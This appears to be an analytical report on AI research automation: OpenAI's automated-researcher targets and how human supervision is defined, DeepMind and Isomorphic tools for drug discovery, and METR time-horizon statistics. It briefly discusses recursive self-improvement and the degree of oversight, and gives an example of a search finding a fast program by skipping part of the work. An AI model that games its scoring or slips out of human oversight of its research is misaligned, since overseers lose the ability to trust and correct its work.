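Suppose an agent finishes a task that would take a researcher three days, and she corrects it five times along the way. The agent seems to qualify because it worked under human direction. Five corrections divide the 24 working hours into six stretches that average four hours each, which is less than the five hours that Pachocki claimed for OpenAI's models in October 2025. By this measure, the agent may have shown no more independence than those models did. However, it also had to keep track of the whole project between corrections, which a series of separate four-hour tasks would not require. If each correction fixed a mistake the agent would never have noticed, though, the researcher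 did the hardest part of the work.

A different agent needs no corrections but succeeds only one time in three. It "can" do the task, in the sense that a basketball player who makes a third of her shots from halfway can score from there. Whether it is any use depends on how long it takes to check its work. Let $T$ be the time the researcher would need to do the task herself, $p$ the agent's chance of success on each attempt, and $c$ the time she needs to check each attempt. If the attempts are independent, she checks $1/p$ of them on average before she finds a good one, so delegating the task saves her time only if

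$$\frac{c}{p} < T$$

For a three-day task with a success rate of one third, each check has to take less than a day. This is easy if the result is a program that passes or fails its tests, but much harder if it is a claim that a new training method works, because she may have to repeat the experiment to find out. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Attempts may also fail for the same reason every time, in which case trying again won't help.

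The last case is a task based on the wrong question. A researcher asks the agent which of two ways of filtering data produces a better small model. The agent runs the comparison correctly and reports that the first filter works better. Months later, her team discovers that the second works better for large models, the only ones that mattered. Under OpenAI's definition the agent succeeded, because it carried out a well-defined task. A good human intern might have asked at the start whether small models could settle the question. The definition does not distinguish an agent that would ask this from one that wouldn't, although the difference would matter greatly for a system that runs whole projects.

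A definition that outsiders could check would settle these points before the test begins. For example, OpenAI could draw 100 tasks at random from those its researchers started in a given month, limited to tasks that take a skilled person two to five days. The system would pass if it completed at least 70 on the first attempt, with no more than 30 minutes of human help on each. Researchers would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the work, and would note any tasks that had been a bad idea. With 70 successes, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. Measuring how long people take would be the expensive part. If people did all 100 tasks for comparison, at three days each, they would need 300 working days, which is a lot for a university laboratory but not for OpenAI.

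The random draw matters because researchers choose what to delegate. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rate would understate the improvement if staff started handing over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

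OpenAI's published measurements are a reasonable way to follow a trend, but they were not a test of this kind. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The results don't show that the intern passed, because OpenAI never said what score it needed. The longest tasks for which OpenAI's text gives an intervention rate were also in the four-to-eight-hour range, well short of a few days.

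Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. An outside evaluator such as METR could take over at least the last two. The evaluator would need to see confidential research, and OpenAI might insist on redactions, as Anthropic did when METR assessed it. But the test's rules and pass rate reveal very little about how to build a model, so OpenAI could publish both even if it kept every task secret.

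### How much the automated researcher would decide

The intended autonomy of the 2028 system is less clear, because OpenAI writes of "human supervision" while journalists describe something that needs much less of it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, expected a system that would choose what to investigate and run its experiments with less help from people. Harvey wrote of entire research projects done "without human hand-holding". The strongest interpretation is in The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. These are journalists' words, though they are a natural reading of Pachocki's phrase "fully automated".

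The accounts conflict less than they appear to. In April, according to The Transcript Desk, Pachocki gave "Go improve model capability" as an example of an instruction that no system could yet carry out but that one might eventually. A person who gave that instruction would set the goal, but the system would have to choose every research question, decide which results to believe, and drop the ideas that weren't working. OpenAI could then truthfully say that people set the system's goals, and Kahn that it sets its own questions.

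On the livestream, Pachocki said he expected "high level goal setting" to remain human, and described it as picking which pursuits to chase. This rules out an AI that decides by itself to study something else. His description leaves open whether a pursuit is as narrow as a particular training method or as broad as building better models, and most of what researchers do falls between the two.

"Supervision" can cover just as wide a range of arrangements. A supervisor might approve every experiment, or might read a summary once a month and have the power to stop the work. In September 2026, people at OpenAI still judged the results and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. If the automated researcher judged the results and people decided only about scaling and deployment, they would still be supervising it, but the AI would be making nearly all the scientific judgements. OpenAI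 has not said which of these decisions it intends to hand over. Pachocki came closest in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published the same day. Kahn reports that he described the challenge as automating AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", but this states an aim without specifying what people would do.

Whether AI does the "significant fraction" of research mentioned in June depends on what one counts. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 hours for every hour that people in its research organisation worked. By that measure, AI was already doing 76% of the work, and OpenAI had met its 2028 target a year and a half early. If one counts ideas instead, OpenAI had made little progress towards the target. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's specialists said in November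 that the key ideas behind two of its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had still come mainly from people.

It can be hard to judge whether a system has met the 2028 target, because an observer can't tell from the rules for human oversight how much the person contributed. For example, a system might work on a six-month project and need a person to approve its request for computing power every two weeks. If she approves all 13 requests unchanged, she has supervised a fully autonomous project. If she rejects four and suggests something better each time, the system looks more like a very good intern.

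A checkable version of the target would therefore have to specify how broad the instructions are as well as how long the project is. One way to test it is to give the same one-page brief to the AI system and to a team of experienced researchers, with equal computing power, and ask outside experts which results they would build on. The evaluators would also record every human decision that changed the direction of the AI's work. Such a test would be difficult because large projects are slow and few. If the system succeeded in seven projects out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 93%. If each project takes the human team six months, the comparison has to start by September 2027 for the results to be ready in March 2028.

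OpenAI could instead judge the system by whether its models improve faster. That would measure something that matters, but more computing power or better human ideas could have the same effect. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its September post, noting that its researchers were running more experiments but also had far more computing power than in 2025.

The company's later statements do not settle how independent the system would be. When OpenAI published a follow-up report in November, it wrote that people were "still central to AI development" and that the report "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. These statements are compatible with the "fully automated AI researcher" of 2025, though they sound like a retreat from it. If the automated researcher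 proposed each improvement and a person had to approve it before the next model used it, the process would fall short of full RSI even though the AI did all the research. OpenAI hasn't said whether it draws the distinction this way.

### From AI research to other sciences

Both milestones are mainly about AI research. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information read them that way the day after the livestream, and described the automated researcher as AI that can do research to improve itself. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that the system is meant to advance alignment and deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. In March, Heaven reported a much broader ambition that included mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, business and policy. In theory the system would take on any problem that someone can express in text, code or whiteboard scribbles. That would include designing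 a biology experiment, but somebody would still have to carry out the experiment.

OpenAI has made forecasts of scientific discovery alongside the milestones, but the two aren't clearly connected. In June 2025, Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that systems that can figure out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026. He also wrote that progress would look very different if AI let researchers do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. On the October livestream, he said it was plausible that models would begin to make small discoveries in 2026 and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. Nine days later, OpenAI published a statement, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), that also discussed discoveries in those two years.

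The closest OpenAI has come to giving a figure for science as a whole was in the same livestream. Introducing a video about the history of science, Altman asked viewers to imagine 200 years of discoveries "in 20 years or in two years". Twenty years would mean a tenfold speedup, the same as Amodei's. Two years would mean a hundredfold speedup, or a century of progress per year, which Amodei doubts is possible in biology. But Altman was only asking viewers to imagine this, and he did not tie either number to the automated researcher or to a date.

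He also did not say what makes a discovery small. OpenAI claimed in an account of early scientific work with GPT-5, its main model of 2025, that the model could help researchers "under expert oversight". It said the examples were curated rather than a systematic sample, and warned that GPT-5 could make up citations and proofs, and could follow unproductive lines of reasoning if nobody corrected it. OpenAI's tone was more confident by January 2026. Kevin Weil, the vice president in charge of OpenAI for Science, said in OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) that science was "entering a new acceleration phase". He cited growing use and the quality of the work, but scientists can adopt a tool quickly without making discoveries faster.

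The results OpenAI released in October 2026 are better evidence. According to the Romanian article *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*, the company first published AI-generated results on 372 important problems in mathematics, then turned to computer science and physics. One manuscript suggests that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain problems have no fast solution, may be false. If the proof holds up, it will be more than a small discovery, and Altman's forecast for 2026 will have been too modest, at least for mathematics and theoretical computer science.

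In these fields, an AI can produce a complete result on a computer and experts can check it by reading. Even the physics manuscript concerns a mathematical conjecture about solutions to the wave equation, which describes how sound and light spread. OpenAI left much of the checking and explanation to outside specialists, but nobody had to grow cells or build a detector. The results are therefore weak evidence of how fast OpenAI's systems could advance biology or experimental physics.

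An automated AI researcher could help those fields indirectly, by producing better models sooner. In April, Pachocki said that skill at mathematical reasoning carries over to AI research, and he expected training methods that work in mathematics to extend to fields where it is harder to tell whether an answer is right. He argued that long projects pose this difficulty in every field. A mathematician who spends a year on a problem will know at the end whether she has solved it, but on the first day she has no clear test of what to do next. A model that learns to judge partial progress in mathematics might then do the same in medicine. This is a plausible reason to expect better scientific judgement, but each experiment would still take just as long to run.

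A simple calculation shows how much biology would gain from faster AI research alone. Suppose ordinary AI research would take $T$ years to produce a model that multiplies the pace of biology by $b$. If automated researchers make AI research $g$ times faster, the model arrives after $T/g$ years instead, and biology gains

$$(b-1)\left(T-\frac{T}{g}\right)$$

years' worth of progress from having it early. If the model would have taken four years, AI research doubles in speed, and the model makes biology 50% faster, then biology gains one year's worth of progress. Even if AI research became instantaneous, the gain would be only two. Later models would arrive sooner too and might have a larger $b$, so the total could be much greater. But a tenfold speedup in biology needs a $b$ of ten, and that depends on what a model can do about slow experiments and missing data.

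Pachocki seems to accept this. In the April podcast he said that a model meant to cure cancer would have to learn about the real world, perhaps by running experiments and learning from the results. He expected AI to drive many of the ideas and much of the design in science, with people in the loop and laboratories built to run the large numbers of experiments it proposed. That is close to Amodei's virtual biologist, and it requires much more than an automated AI researcher whose experiments are all computer programs. OpenAI also plans to pay for some of this real-world work. On the livestream, Altman announced that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing disease and protecting society against the risks of AI. For disease research, he said the money would go to uses including generating new data and giving grants to scientists.

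## Google DeepMind's forecast of ending disease and its tools for scientists

Demis Hassabis has forecast a bigger result than Amodei or Altman, but has said less about the AI that would achieve it. Google DeepMind has been building AI systems for scientists for years, and these show how he divides the work between AI and people. A person sets the problem in all the main ones. His forecast may therefore require only much better versions of these tools, not an autonomous AI scientist.

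Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that he founded in 2021 to design drugs with AI.

### Forecasts and hopes

Hassabis made his tentative forecast about disease in the *60 Minutes* interview of April 2025. He said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", a claim that Trefethen and Dattani examined on their podcast *Hard Drugs*. He gave a timeframe only when the interviewer asked about the end of disease, answering that it was attainable within the next decade or so, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*. In a post about the interview, he expressed only a hope, with no date, that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease".

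He also said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could cut this "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks" (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). But those ten years include clinical trials, in which 90% of drugs fail (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*). If AI cut only the design stage to a few weeks, patients would still wait years for the drug.

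By September 2025 Hassabis was talking about drug discovery, the stage before trials. Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) reports an interview in which he said he would like discovery to take months instead of years within "the next couple of years", and that he thought this was possible. The article's opening paragraph presents this as a prediction that AI "will soon trim that time to under a year".

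In 2026 he repeated the goal but gave no date. *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?* (2026) reports that at Google's I/O conference in May he spoke of redesigning drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease". In an interview with Semafor after the speech, he said that Isomorphic aimed to cure "hundreds of diseases". In November, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?*, he again said that Isomorphic's mission was to "Solve All Disease". The description of a June video interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), says that he believes AI will help cure every disease within a decade, but those are the interviewer's words.

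Hassabis has also said that a virtual cell, a computer simulation accurate enough to replace many experiments on living cells, may be about ten years away. That timeline is hard to reconcile with his forecast about disease, because if the virtual cell arrives and disease ends around 2035, scientists would have almost no time to use the tool.

### Who does the work in four systems

The table shows which decisions people make when they use the company's main scientific systems and Isomorphic's drug design engine.

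| System | Who picks the problem | Who checks the output | Who runs the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | The scientist who enters the protein's sequence | The scientist, helped by AlphaFold's confidence scores | Laboratory scientists, if they want to confirm the shape |
| AlphaEvolve | People, who also write the scoring function | A program scores every candidate, and people examine the best | A computer |
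| AI co-scientist | A scientist, in a written goal | AI agents rank the hypotheses, and scientists choose among them | Laboratory scientists |
| Isomorphic's engine | Isomorphic's drug designers | The engine predicts each molecule's properties, and chemists choose which to make | Laboratory scientists |

AlphaFold has the least freedom of the four because it answers one kind of question. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis explains that predicting a protein's shape was hard because an average protein could fold into roughly $10^{300}$ shapes, too many for any computer to try. AlphaFold learned patterns from about 150,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades, and it uses them to consider only plausible shapes. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how pairs of biological molecules fit together, including a protein and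 a possible drug.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. People supply a starting program and code that runs and scores each new version. Google's Gemini models generate changes, and the best-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes. This loop can repeat many times without human involvement. One search found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

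AlphaEvolve therefore needs very little intervention, but people still have to choose its goal carefully. If they score programs only on speed, the search may find one that is fast because it skips part of the work. AlphaEvolve also suits only problems where a computer can grade the answer, and nobody can write a function that calculates how many patients a proposed Alzheimer's treatment would help.

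AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, comes closest to doing a scientist's thinking. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Several AI agents then generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them by comparing them in pairs, and refine the highest-ranked ones. In one test, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer by experiment but had not published it, and after about two days the system's top hypothesis matched their finding. However, they had chosen a question they knew had an answer, and they had given the system one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of that answer.

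Isomorphic's engine, IsoDDE, helps chemists find molecules that might work as drugs. There are about $10^{60}$ possible drug-like molecules, while companies usually test libraries of between 100,000 and a billion, according to 凤凰网's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026). That article, which is very enthusiastic, describes a designer giving the engine a brief, after which it generates and improves molecules by itself for several days. Even a computer that checked a trillion molecules a second for a year would get through only about $3 \times 10^{19}$, a negligible share of the total, so the engine, like AlphaFold, has to rely on learned patterns to skip almost all of them.

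The engine also estimates how tightly each molecule binds to its target, which helps chemists decide which ones to test (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). The engine may work alone for days, but only after someone else has chosen the target.

### How accurate the predictions are

AlphaFold has passed the most convincing test of any of these systems. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so entrants can't adjust their systems to fit the answers. The entrants receive only the amino acid sequences, and independent assessors score the predicted shapes against the measured ones from 0 to 100. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and a score of about 90 is considered comparable to an experiment.

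The evidence for IsoDDE is weaker. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports Isomorphic's results on Runs N' Poses, a set of problems in which a system predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. On the problems least like its training data, IsoDDE succeeded 50% of the time, more than 26 percentage points better than AlphaFold 3. This is a big help to a chemist choosing 100 molecules to test, but she still has to run the tests.

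Isomorphic also tested the engine on cereblon, a protein that helps cells destroy faulty proteins. Scientists had assumed for more than 15 years that drugs could bind to it at only one site, until a recent experiment found a second. IsoDDE predicted both sites from the protein's amino acid sequence alone. However, Isomorphic chose the example after the experiment, and a test on one protein can't show how often the engine predicts binding sites that don't exist. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that no one has independently replicated the company's results.

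### From better predictions to the end of disease

Hassabis's interviews suggest how he thinks disease could end. He speaks most clearly about autonomy in Hassabis and Manyika, where he says that "for the next decade or so" scientists should think of AI as a tool, and conjectures and hypotheses "are going to come from the human experts". He expects AI to make those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient.

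Hassabis's forecast about scientists' efficiency covers about the same decade as his forecast about disease. The speedup is at least as large as Amodei's tenfold one, even though Amodei rejects the view of AI as merely a tool for biologists. But Amodei's figure is for the pace of biology as a whole, while Hassabis's is for the efficiency of each scientist. Biology may speed up less than individual scientists do, because a scientist who designs experiments ten times faster still has to wait for cells to grow.

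To cure a disease with a drug, scientists first have to know what the drug should act on. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, argues that the bottleneck in drug development is finding the right target. IsoDDE is of limited use here, because even a molecule that binds perfectly to the wrong protein won't cure the disease. Greka proposes predicting how human cells respond to anything that might cause disease. A virtual cell would make these predictions, among others.

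Hassabis would build a biological simulation in stages. AlphaFold 3 models interactions between pairs of molecules, but a cell depends on long chains of interactions between many molecules. He would next model one such chain, called a pathway, then a simple cell such as yeast, then part of a more complex organism, and eventually a whole organism. Scientists would explore ideas in the simulation and confirm their findings in the laboratory.

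He also lists three features that make a problem suitable for today's AI: an enormous number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective. Protein folding had all three, with 150,000 measured structures as data. Simulating a cell also involves an enormous number of possible answers, but nobody has comparable data for everything that happens inside a cell. There is also no single measure of whether a simulated cell is right, since a model might predict growth well and the response to a drug badly. AlphaFold's success is therefore only modest evidence that a virtual cell will follow within ten years.

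If it did, it might reduce the need for an autonomous scientist. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs. If each simulation takes a second, a program a few lines long could use 1,000 computers to simulate switching off every pair in a little over two days. No AI would have to guess which pairs were promising. People would still have to define what counts as a healthier cell, but an automatic search like AlphaEvolve's could do much of the remaining work.

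The drug would then have to satisfy regulators. Suppose a company wants to replace a safety test with a model's prediction. The regulator needs to know how often the model misses a danger, and a few successes don't tell it much. If a model makes $n$ predictions that turn out to be correct, and none that turns out to be wrong, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

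After 20 successes, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes, and all 300 drugs would first have to go through the ordinary tests to show that the predictions were right. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly asks companies to show that a model is credible for the particular question it is meant to answer. Making the AI more independent would not shorten this process, although making it more accurate would once it had built up a record. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, told Lichtenberg that AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline but that no algorithm could bypass human safety trials.

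Developing drugs for many diseases may not require autonomous AI, because people could supervise the work. In November 2026, Hassabis said that Isomorphic was building a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year", according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*. If each drug needed ten years of scientists' time for decisions and checking, 300 a year would occupy 3,000 scientists, and large drug companies already employ more researchers than that. But there are about 7,000 known rare diseases alone, and making one drug for each would take 23 years at that rate. To finish within a decade, scientists would need drugs that each treat several diseases, which is why Greka looks for mechanisms that diseases share.

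None of these steps clearly requires an AI that chooses its own goals. Such an AI would help most at the beginning, with diseases whose causes nobody understands and for which there is no good simulation to search. The forecast covers those diseases, and somebody has to think of the right hypothesis for them. Hassabis calls asking the right question "the hardest part of science".

### General AI and longer-running agents

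Hassabis probably had more than tools in mind. In the CBS interview in which he talked about the end of disease, he also predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was five to ten years away. He defines AGI as AI with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, so it would have to be able to come up with original hypotheses. He suggests testing this by training an AI only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If an AI that could pass this test arrived in 2030, it would be available for half of the decade in his forecast about disease.

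Hassabis has become more confident since then. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that agents were "starting to work" and that AI was accelerating areas of science and mathematics. Google had just shown its agent product Antigravity 2.0 building a computer operating system by itself for less than $1,000, a task that Albergotti says would once have taken teams of engineers months. In August Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" (ETV Bharat, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). AI co-scientist already proposes some hypotheses, and he may no longer believe that scientists will supply all of them until the mid-2030s.

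Isomorphic is also moving beyond prediction. In its funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described "powerful proprietary agents that navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". It did not say how long these agents work or what they decide, and it credited its human team with designing the molecules. Others in the industry want AI to have more autonomy. *The Case for a Fully Autonomous Drug Discovery Pipeline* (2026) describes a proposal from researchers at Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, and Eli Lilly, one of Isomorphic's partners, to join the AI systems that now handle separate steps into one that runs from start to finish.

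The dates, though, are hard to reconcile with the view that the forecast depends on AGI. Hassabis has suggested that AGI might take another decade or more to have much effect on the physical world, because factories and robots would still be subject to physical laws. Based on the estimate he gave in 2025 for AGI's arrival, that effect would come in the 2040s, too late to end disease by 2035. The forecast is easier to defend if most of the progress comes from prediction tools and AGI helps towards the end. If AGI is close, it is harder to tell whether the forecast depends on AGI or mainly on prediction tools.

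### Critics and Isomorphic's record

Hassabis has promised cures, but he also said at Davos in January 2026 that today's AI cannot invent its own hypotheses. Some critics, including Applied Symbiotic Intelligence in *Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer. Discipline Might*, see a contradiction, but the two statements are compatible if people supply the hypotheses, as he expects. That is a lot to ask of people, who would need enough good ideas about every disease, including those they have failed to cure for decades. The AI would only help them test the ideas faster.

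Jeffrey Reid, co-founder of the Regeneron Genetics Center, which looks for drug targets in people's genes, makes a broader criticism. In *Only a Constellation of Stars* (2026), he places Isomorphic in a 55-year pattern of respected institutions promising to cure everything. None kept the promise, though most made real but less dramatic progress. He also argues that AlphaFold's success doesn't carry over smoothly to ending disease, because AlphaFold solved a problem in chemistry and geometry, while ending disease involves physiology, immunology, pharmacology, trial design and more.

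For comparison, Reid cites his own centre, which since 2014 has sequenced the protein-coding genes of nearly three million people and delivered more than forty new drug targets and treatment programmes. One target, ANGPTL3, led to a drug for an inherited form of high cholesterol that American regulators approved in 2021. Reid calls this an unqualified success, but it amounts to fewer than four targets and programmes a year, while Hassabis wants hundreds of drugs a year.

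The history of failed promises is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it doesn't show whether this technology is different. Hassabis could point out that scientists had also failed to solve protein folding for fifty years. Reid's point about the gap between proteins and patients is harder to answer, because only a working virtual cell or a successful drug would show that AI can close it.

BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C* notes that Isomorphic has raised at least $7.7 billion without disclosing a clinical programme. In January 2026 Hassabis expected the company's first clinical trials to begin by the end of the year. In November he declined to give a new target for its first cancer drug, but said that regulatory submissions were on track and that there would be more to announce in 2027. NDTV's report describes the first cancer programme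 as "near preclinical studies", while The Pharma Letter had described several candidates as already in the safety studies required before a company can apply to test a drug in people. The two accounts may refer to different programmes, but outsiders can't tell because Isomorphic has not publicly named any of its candidates.

Other companies are further along. Insilico has an AI-discovered drug in a late-stage trial in China, though no regulator has approved an AI-designed drug. Isomorphic has more than 20 programmes under way, and its president, Max Jaderberg, told Lichtenberg, referring to laboratory work, that it is "humbling when rubber meets the road". The company hasn't explained why its first trial has slipped. But if its engine already produces good molecules within days, letting it work longer without a chemist would save at most a few days on each one.

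## How long AI systems work without help

Amodei and OpenAI both expect AI systems to complete tasks that would take a person days or weeks. In METR's tests, the best model of spring 2026 succeeded at only 50% of tasks that would take a person about two working days. Real research has proved harder, and at OpenAI in October 2026, agents working alone failed about two thirds of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

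### METR's horizons in 2026

According to Lee, METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours on the version of METR's chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

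METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time, because too few were hard enough for the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set "nearly saturated", which means the best models were close to solving everything in it.

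Even 31 tasks make a small sample. If a model solves 60% of them, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 77%. On METR's curve with $\beta = 1$, a model at the top of that range has a horizon more than four times as long as that of a model at the bottom.

The human times are uncertain too. For most tasks, METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without this simplification. Including people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

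*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

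The best models in use may be ahead of METR's published horizons. METR has limited capacity, so *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new values, may omit a model for some time after its release, or altogether. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index of model capability to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate is inferred from scores on other tests and means little without a success rate.

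### The odds on a 40-hour task

Suppose a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours takes on a task that would take a person a 40-hour week. The simplest assumption is that a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of the work. The model then has a 50% chance of getting through the first 12 hours, a 25% chance of getting through 24, and so on. For a task of length $t$ and a horizon of $h$, the chance of success is

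$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

For 40 hours this gives about 10%.

METR's logistic curve gives a more hopeful answer. Its steepness, $\beta$, can be worked out from a model's horizons at two success rates. METR's older values for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.58$$

A model with this $\beta$ and a 12-hour horizon would complete the 40-hour task with probability

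$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (40/12)^{0.58}} \approx 0.33$$

This is only an illustration, because it combines one model's steepness with another's horizon and extends the curve to tasks longer than most of METR's. The horizon is also very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the chance of success from under 1% to 66% on the constant-rate curve and from 23% to 57% on the logistic one.

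The constant-rate curve fits Opus 4.5 poorly. The model's 50% horizon is 289 minutes, which on this curve implies 80% success on 93-minute tasks, but METR found 80% success only at 27 minutes. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Opus 4.5 failed some short tasks because they needed something it couldn't do, and it may succeed at some very long ones because they consist mostly of things it does well. Its success rate then falls more slowly with task length than it would if every hour carried the same risk of failure.

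A 33% success rate on 40-hour tasks could mean that the model always completes a third of them and never completes the rest, or that it has a one-in-three chance of completing each one. Trying again after a failure is worthwhile only in the second case. In both cases somebody could say that the model "can" do week-long tasks, though people wouldn't usually say that of an engineer who failed at two out of three.

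A higher standard of reliability requires a much longer horizon. For a 90% chance of finishing the 40-hour task, a model's 50% horizon would have to be about 260 hours (six and a half weeks of full-time work) on the constant-rate curve and about 1,700 hours (most of a working year) on the logistic curve. The logistic curve predicts a higher chance of success than the constant-rate curve on tasks beyond the model's horizon, but a lower chance on tasks well within it, because the model fails even some short tasks.

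### Rival doubling times

How soon models might reach those horizons depends on how quickly horizons double. METR originally estimated that they double every seven months. In its January 2026 update, it estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, and expects that if the trend holds, models could do tasks in 2026 that take a person days, and tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates from METR's data that horizons grow about 10 times a year, or double roughly every three and a half months.

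The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and shows when the 50% horizon would reach 260 and 1,700 hours at each rate.

| Doubling time | Basis | 260 hours | 1,700 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3.5 months | *METR Time Horizons* | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| 4 months | Anthropic | August 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | September 2028 | April 2030 |

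Amodei's and OpenAI's dates look reasonable at the faster rates, at least for software tasks of the kind METR uses. At the slowest rate and on the logistic curve, a model would not reliably complete week-long tasks until two years after OpenAI's target for the automated researcher. A task of several months would need a far longer horizon, so the table makes any forecast that requires a system to run whole projects look more plausible than it is.

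The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because an error that makes all the human times too long or too short shifts every model's horizon together. The choice of tasks matters more. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older set of tasks and almost a fifth shorter on the newer one. ErnestScribbler also warns of a possible bias that nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary skilled person, and the true doubling time would be different.

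Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, offers a cross-check. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch measures growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At those rates, the horizon would double every 4.3 or 3.7 months, respectively. The agreement is reassuring, but the rule was derived from METR's results, so the check is not fully independent.

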